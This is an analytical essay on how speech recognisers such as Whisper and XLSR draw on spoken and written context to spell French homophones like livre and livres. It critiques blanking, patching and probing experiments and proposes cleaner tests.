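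Silencing *les* removes the only direct evidence for the plural, so the drop for the XLSR models confirms that they were using it rather than just writing the more common form of each noun. The size of this drop is hard to compare with Whisper's because Whisper assigns a probability to a whole token, while a CTC model like XLSR assigns one to a letter at each frame. The paper doesn't explain how these were combined into the probability of a word.

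Silencing the spoken cue had only a small effect in Whisper, but the researchers kept the original prefix, so the decoder still had the written word *les* as input when it chose between *livre* and *livres*. Even if the model normally uses both the sound and the text, removing one may change nothing when the other provides the same information. Whisper also needed the sound of *les* to write *les* in the first place. The result therefore shows that the decoder can get the noun's number from text it has already written, but not that the spoken cue is irrelevant to the noun's spelling.

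Blanking the written cue is more informative. The decoder could still recover the plural from the intact recording through cross-attention, but its confidence falls considerably, so the audio doesn't make up for the missing word.

Comparing the condition that removes both cues with the one that removes only the written cue shows how much the spoken cue helps as a backup. Mohebbi and colleagues report the same drop in both conditions, which suggests that the backup is weak. This could be a floor effect, though, because blanking the written cue may already bring the probability of *livres* so close to zero that silencing *les* as well can't lower it much further.

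### What else could cause the drop

Whisper's tokeniser can break any text down into bytes, so the model had little chance during training to learn what an unknown token means. The drop may therefore partly reflect a general disturbance from finding one in the middle of a sentence, and the four conditions don't test for this. One could blank a word that has no bearing on number, such as *perdu* in *Elle a perdu les livres*, and subtract the resulting drop from the one for *les*.

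A related weakness of the formula is that it measures only the probability of the correct word and ignores that of the other spelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Whisper gives *livres* a probability of 0.90 and *livre* 0.05, and that blanking *les* reduces these to 0.36 and 0.02. The probability of *livres* drops by 0.54, but the plural is still eighteen times as likely as the singular, so the drop would reflect greater uncertainty about which noun to write, not about whether it is plural.

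The earlier test on BERT dealt with this by considering only the correct word and an incorrect alternative, and scaling their probabilities to add up to 1. In one example from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, BERT had to choose between *were* and *is* in a sentence whose subject was *pictures*. Replacing *pictures* with an unknown token lowered the probability of *were* by 0.99, so it fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.01, and *is* became almost certain.

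If BERT had only lost its evidence about number, it might have ended up near 0.5. Instead it switched to the singular, perhaps because the sentence also contained the singular noun *hat*. So even with the rival included, a drop reflects both the loss of the cue and the influence of the remaining words.

Swapping the cue would be a cleaner test than blanking it. One could keep the recording of *les livres*, write *le* in the prefix, and compare the probabilities of *livre* and *livres*. The input would be much less strange, since *le* is an ordinary French word, and the spoken and written cues would conflict. If Whisper wrote *livre*, the written cue would have had more influence than the spoken one.

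### Why removal is acceptable here

Mohebbi's use of this kind of test is consistent with his objection to removing words when measuring context mixing. He objects because the model's attention may shift once a word is missing, so removing one may not show what a layer did with the original sentence.

The confidence test checks whether the final transcription depends on the cue. If the model can fully compensate for losing *ils* by using the other plural words in the sentence about the competitors, the transcription doesn't depend on it, however much *ils* contributed in the original run. Removing the cue can therefore test a claim about the output, but it can't measure how much of the cue each layer mixed in.

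*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* made the same division and compared the two kinds of measurement. The researchers combined the scores from all of BERT's layers into one score per word, then correlated these with the drops from blanking each word. Value Zeroing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.26 for the pre-trained model and 0.31 for the fine-tuned one, while the correlation for raw attention was slightly negative. Even the highest correlations are weak, so a high mixing score alone is a poor guide to how much the output would change without the word.

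For the speech models, the evidence for the written cue therefore comes mostly from the blanking result, with the layer scores as support. Mohebbi and colleagues averaged the drops in confidence over the three sizes of Whisper, so differences between the sizes aren't visible. Their probes recovered number more easily from the larger encoders, so Whisper medium might lose less confidence than Whisper base when the written cue is missing. Separate results for each size would help to settle how much the encoder contributes, especially since *Beyond Transcription* (2025) later found signs of contextual information in Whisper's encoder.

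## Does Whisper's encoder leave context to the decoder?

For French number agreement, Whisper's decoder seems to identify the plural mostly from the text it has already written. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded more broadly that encoder-decoder models handle context mainly in the decoder. That is too strong as a general rule, because other studies have found signs of context in Whisper's encoder, and how a model uses context seems to depend on its training and size as well as its design.

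### What else differs between the models

The Whisper and XLSR models differ in training objective and data as well as in architecture. Only the XLSR models finished their training on transcribed French, where silent plurals are common and the encoder has to resolve them. Fine-tuning Whisper on the same recordings might make its encoder mix in more of the determiner, even if the model kept its decoder.

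*Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the training objective matters. The researchers compared two versions of OWSM, an open model built on Whisper's design. The two were similar in size and architecture, but only one had learned to translate speech. For each spoken sentence, the researchers searched for its translation among recordings in another language, using only the similarity of the encoder's representations. They removed sentences with names and loanwords, which sound alike across languages. The search worked better with the version trained on translation, especially in its final layers, and only weakly with the other.

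Training data may matter just as much. Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, made 20 short recordings in which one speaker says a distorted sentence, a second asks for a repetition, and the first says it again clearly. They checked whether a model could transcribe a target word in the distorted version. The largest Whisper models reached 85%, while Canary and OWSM v3, which are also encoder-decoder models of similar size, reached only 40%. These figures are rough, since they represent 17 and 8 correct answers out of 20, but the gap is large. Flynn and Ragni suspect that the diversity, quality and amount of training data are important.

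Model design affected the results too. The CTC version of Parakeet, another speech recogniser, did 55.6% worse on this test than a version with a transducer, an output stage that also uses the text written so far.

A fair way to test the architecture would be to train the same encoder on the same French recordings, once with a CTC layer and once with a decoder, and then repeat the homophone experiments. Comparing the existing CTC and encoder-decoder versions of OWSM would be easier, but would only approximate this test.

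### When the useful context comes later

In Flynn and Ragni's test, the clear repetition comes after the target word. Whisper transcribes in order, so when the decoder reaches the target, its prefix contains nothing from the repetition. Without the repetition in the recording, no model scored above 35%. The largest Whisper models must therefore have used the later audio. Either the encoder carried information back to the earlier frames, or cross-attention read it directly from the later ones.

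The French test set can't reveal this ability, because a determiner or subject pronoun normally comes before its noun or verb and is already in the prefix.

In some French sentences, the cue to a homophone's spelling comes after it. *Leurs livres sont rouges* ("Their books are red") sounds the same as *Leur livre est rouge* until the verb. To write *leurs* correctly, the decoder needs the sound of *sont*, two words later. Silencing that verb and measuring the change in the probability of *leurs* would show how well Whisper uses spoken context when there is no written cue.

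### White rice and white lice

The main counter-evidence comes from *Beyond Transcription*, in which Neta Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 spoken sentences. Each contained an unexpected word that sounds similar to one more likely in context, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the more likely word in 153 of them.

The researchers then tried to undo these errors by patching. They ran the model on white noise and stored its internal activations. Next, they ran it on the original sentence, but replaced the output of one part of one layer, such as its self-attention or feed-forward network, with the output from the noise. They checked whether this restored the spoken word in the transcript. They also tested Qwen2-Audio, which combines the same encoder with a large language model as its decoder.

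| | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in which the model wrote the likelier word | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Errors that patching corrected | 136 | 176 |
| Corrected through encoder components | 130 | 171 |
| Corrected through decoder components | 126 | 147 |

Putting the right noise patch into the encoder corrected 85% of Whisper's errors. If the encoder processed only sound, noise should have made the model worse at recognising the spoken word. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also represents contextual expectations, and that the decoder doesn't make all the contextual decisions.

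The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because an error counts as corrected if any one of many patches works. Whisper-large-v3 has 32 encoder layers, each with a self-attention and a feed-forward component, so each sentence gets at least 64 attempts. If each patch independently had a 3% chance of flipping the word for reasons unrelated to context, at least one would succeed in 86% of cases. Real patches aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the result needs a baseline.

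The overlap between the two routes is also suspicious. If the 136 corrected errors are all those that any patch corrected, then 120 of them could be corrected from either the encoder or the decoder. In many of these, *rice* may have scored only slightly higher than *lice*, so almost any disturbance could have reversed the order. The other 547 sentences, which Whisper got right, could provide a baseline. If the same patches turned a correct *lice* into *rice* about as often, the corrections would be weak evidence of where context enters.

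The comparison with Qwen2-Audio is more informative because the two models have the same encoder. Qwen2-Audio, which uses a language model as its decoder, made 98 more contextual errors than Whisper. The difference must arise after the encoder, so the decoder strongly influences how far context overrides sound.

Glazer and colleagues also tested the encoder for meaning. They synthesised 50 terms from each of 11 categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell the categories apart two at a time. At the last encoder layer, average accuracy was 85.6%. (It is unclear how many pairs this covers. The main text says 66 and the appendix 47, while 11 categories make 55.)

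These probes used isolated terms, so they test whether the encoder represents a word's meaning, not whether it mixes in information from neighbouring words. Sound may also have helped, since many country names end in *-ia* and many profession names in *-er*. Shim and colleagues' translation search is better evidence of meaning because it controls for pronunciation. But it matches recordings frame by frame, so it too could succeed largely on the meanings of individual words.

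### How both findings can be true

The two studies tested different kinds of context. *White rice* is a common phrase, so an encoder could learn it as a familiar stretch of sound. Agreement is more abstract, because *les* makes almost any noun plural, including nouns that rarely follow it in the training data. An encoder could be good at recognizing common phrases and still leave most agreement to the decoder.

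Mohebbi and colleagues also kept only correct transcriptions, while Glazer and colleagues patched only errors, where context had overridden the sound of the word. Context can't override sound in the choice between *livre* and *livres*, which sound the same, so the French test would miss effects of context in the encoder that appear mainly when context conflicts with the audio.

Model size could also explain part of the difference. The largest model in the French study was Whisper medium, which has 24 encoder layers, and the study's probes detected grammatical number more easily in larger encoders. Whisper-large-v3 has 32 encoder layers and may capture more of this information before the decoder starts. Running the homophone test on it would be a simple way to find out.

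The French study therefore supports a claim about correct number agreement in small and medium-sized Whisper models when the cue is already in the prefix. The patching study supports the weaker claim that a larger model's encoder can influence contextual errors. Neither study measures the encoder's share of all contextual work.

### Reading the encoder layer by layer

Mohebbi also helped develop *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023), a more direct way to examine the encoder. It skips the remaining encoder layers and passes an intermediate layer's output straight to the decoder, which transcribes the speech from it. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues applied this method to Whisper in nine languages, including French.

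In Whisper medium, the first 7 encoder layers produced no text. In the published English example, the speaker says "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". Layers 8 to 14 produced unrelated text, and layer 15 produced nearly the whole sentence, but with "not news" instead of "not in use". The phrase became "not used" at layer 20 and "not in use" at layer 21.

In the French study, the cue contribution in the same model rose slightly in layers 19 to 21, and probe accuracy jumped at layer 20. The transcription is of only one sentence, and "not news" sounds much like "not in use", so the later layers may have corrected it by representing the sound better rather than by using context.

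The empty output from the early layers is also ambiguous. Langedijk and colleagues warn that these layers may represent information in a form that the decoder can't use, because it was trained only on the last layer's output. Fluent output can mislead too. When Glazer and colleagues applied a similar method to Whisper-large-v3, the decoder's output from layer 26 for a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The grammar probably came from the decoder, which filled in what it couldn't get from the audio.

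### How far context reaches in the audio

An encoder needs only nearby context to resolve most of the French homophones. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) measured how much context speech encoders use. They removed the audio outside a window around each frame and checked how much the frame's representation changed. For HuBERT, a self-supervised model similar to wav2vec 2.0, about 2 seconds on either side was enough. That is about five words at the average word length in the French test set, which easily includes a neighbouring determiner.

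Meng and colleagues also measured how strongly each frame's representation depends on the other frames. In HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM (another self-supervised model), this dependence increased up to layer 7 of 12 and then levelled off. The XLSR models mixed in the cue at a similar relative depth, around layers 10 to 15 of 24. The match is only suggestive, because Meng and colleagues used smaller English models without fine-tuning. Training for transcription may lead models to use more context, since in their experiments a model trained to classify words used more than one trained to classify individual sounds. Flynn and Ragni's encoder-only recognisers, trained on long recordings, benefited from up to 21.8 minutes of context.

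Whisper's encoder also works locally. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a 2023 analysis of the smallest Whisper model, found that the model still produced a recognisable transcript of a sample recording when each encoder frame could attend only to the nearest 75 frames on either side. That is 1.5 seconds in each direction, again enough to reach a determiner, so local attention alone doesn't mean that the encoder leaves grammar to the decoder.

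A technique from the same analysis could answer this question for homophones. The researcher replaced half a second of the encoder's output with output from silent padding, and only the words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript. With *les livres*, one could let the encoder process the whole recording, then replace the output frames of *les* in the same way and blank the written *les* in the prefix. The decoder could then get the plural only from the remaining frames. If it still assigned a higher probability to *livres* than to *livre*, the encoder must have passed information about the plural from the frames of *les* to other frames. Silencing *les* in the recording can't show this, because it removes the cue before the encoder can use it.

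### More than one cue

Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one phenomenon, with one cue per target, and only models trained for speech recognition. Mohebbi's later work with Amirzadeh and colleagues examines multiple cues, but in text models. BERT relied most on the earliest cues and GPT-2 on the latest. This preference remained when the researchers replaced the names used as first cues with *he* or *she*, so it wasn't an effect of the names.

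As in GPT-2, each position in Whisper's decoder has access only to earlier text. If the decoder also favours the latest cue, then in the sentence about the competitors it would rely more on *ils* than on *leurs* or *concurrents*, and marking only *ils* as the cue would be a reasonable simplification. The BERT result is harder to extend to the XLSR models. Like BERT, they can use context from both sides, but such encoders seem to use only a few seconds of audio, so an early cue may be too far away.

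In the biographies, all the cues agreed on the person's gender, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they conflict. The "white lice" sentences come closer to testing this, but their conflict is between context and the sound of the target itself.

### Speech models built on language models

Many newer speech recognisers feed audio representations into a large language model pretrained on text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) treats these as a third generation, after CTC encoders and Whisper. Their decoders contain far more knowledge of language than Whisper's, so they might rely more on the prefix and less on the audio.

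The evidence is mixed. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, tested Whisper-v3 and five newer models on English speech. They silenced one word in the recording, kept the correct text as the prefix, and measured

contribution = log p(word | prefix, original audio) − log p(word | prefix, edited audio)

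averaged over the word's tokens. For 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed words, depending on the model, silencing the word less than halved its probability by this measure. Whisper-v3 was at 36%, within the range of the newer models, so a language-model decoder doesn't always mean less reliance on a word's own audio.

Silencing a word had almost no effect on its neighbours. Among words at least two positions away, only 1.33% lost more than half their probability. This extends the French result for silenced cues to more models and to ordinary English speech, but with the same weakness, because the silenced word was still in the prefix. Sailor and colleagues also caution that a low contribution doesn't necessarily mean a word came from linguistic context alone.

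Other work suggests that these models turn speech into something like text before using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that speech models' accuracy collapsed when the text-like information inside them was erased, but not when the same amount was erased at random. This fits Mohebbi and colleagues' conjecture that text is the easier source for a decoder.

Some of the newest models have no separate audio encoder, yet a similar division can still develop. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that changing the accompanying text and images hardly affected the audio representations until layer 12 of 48 in Gemma-4 12B, and until the last of 42 layers in Inkling-Small. These measurements cover the influence of text and images on audio, but not how much one spoken word contributes to another within those layers.
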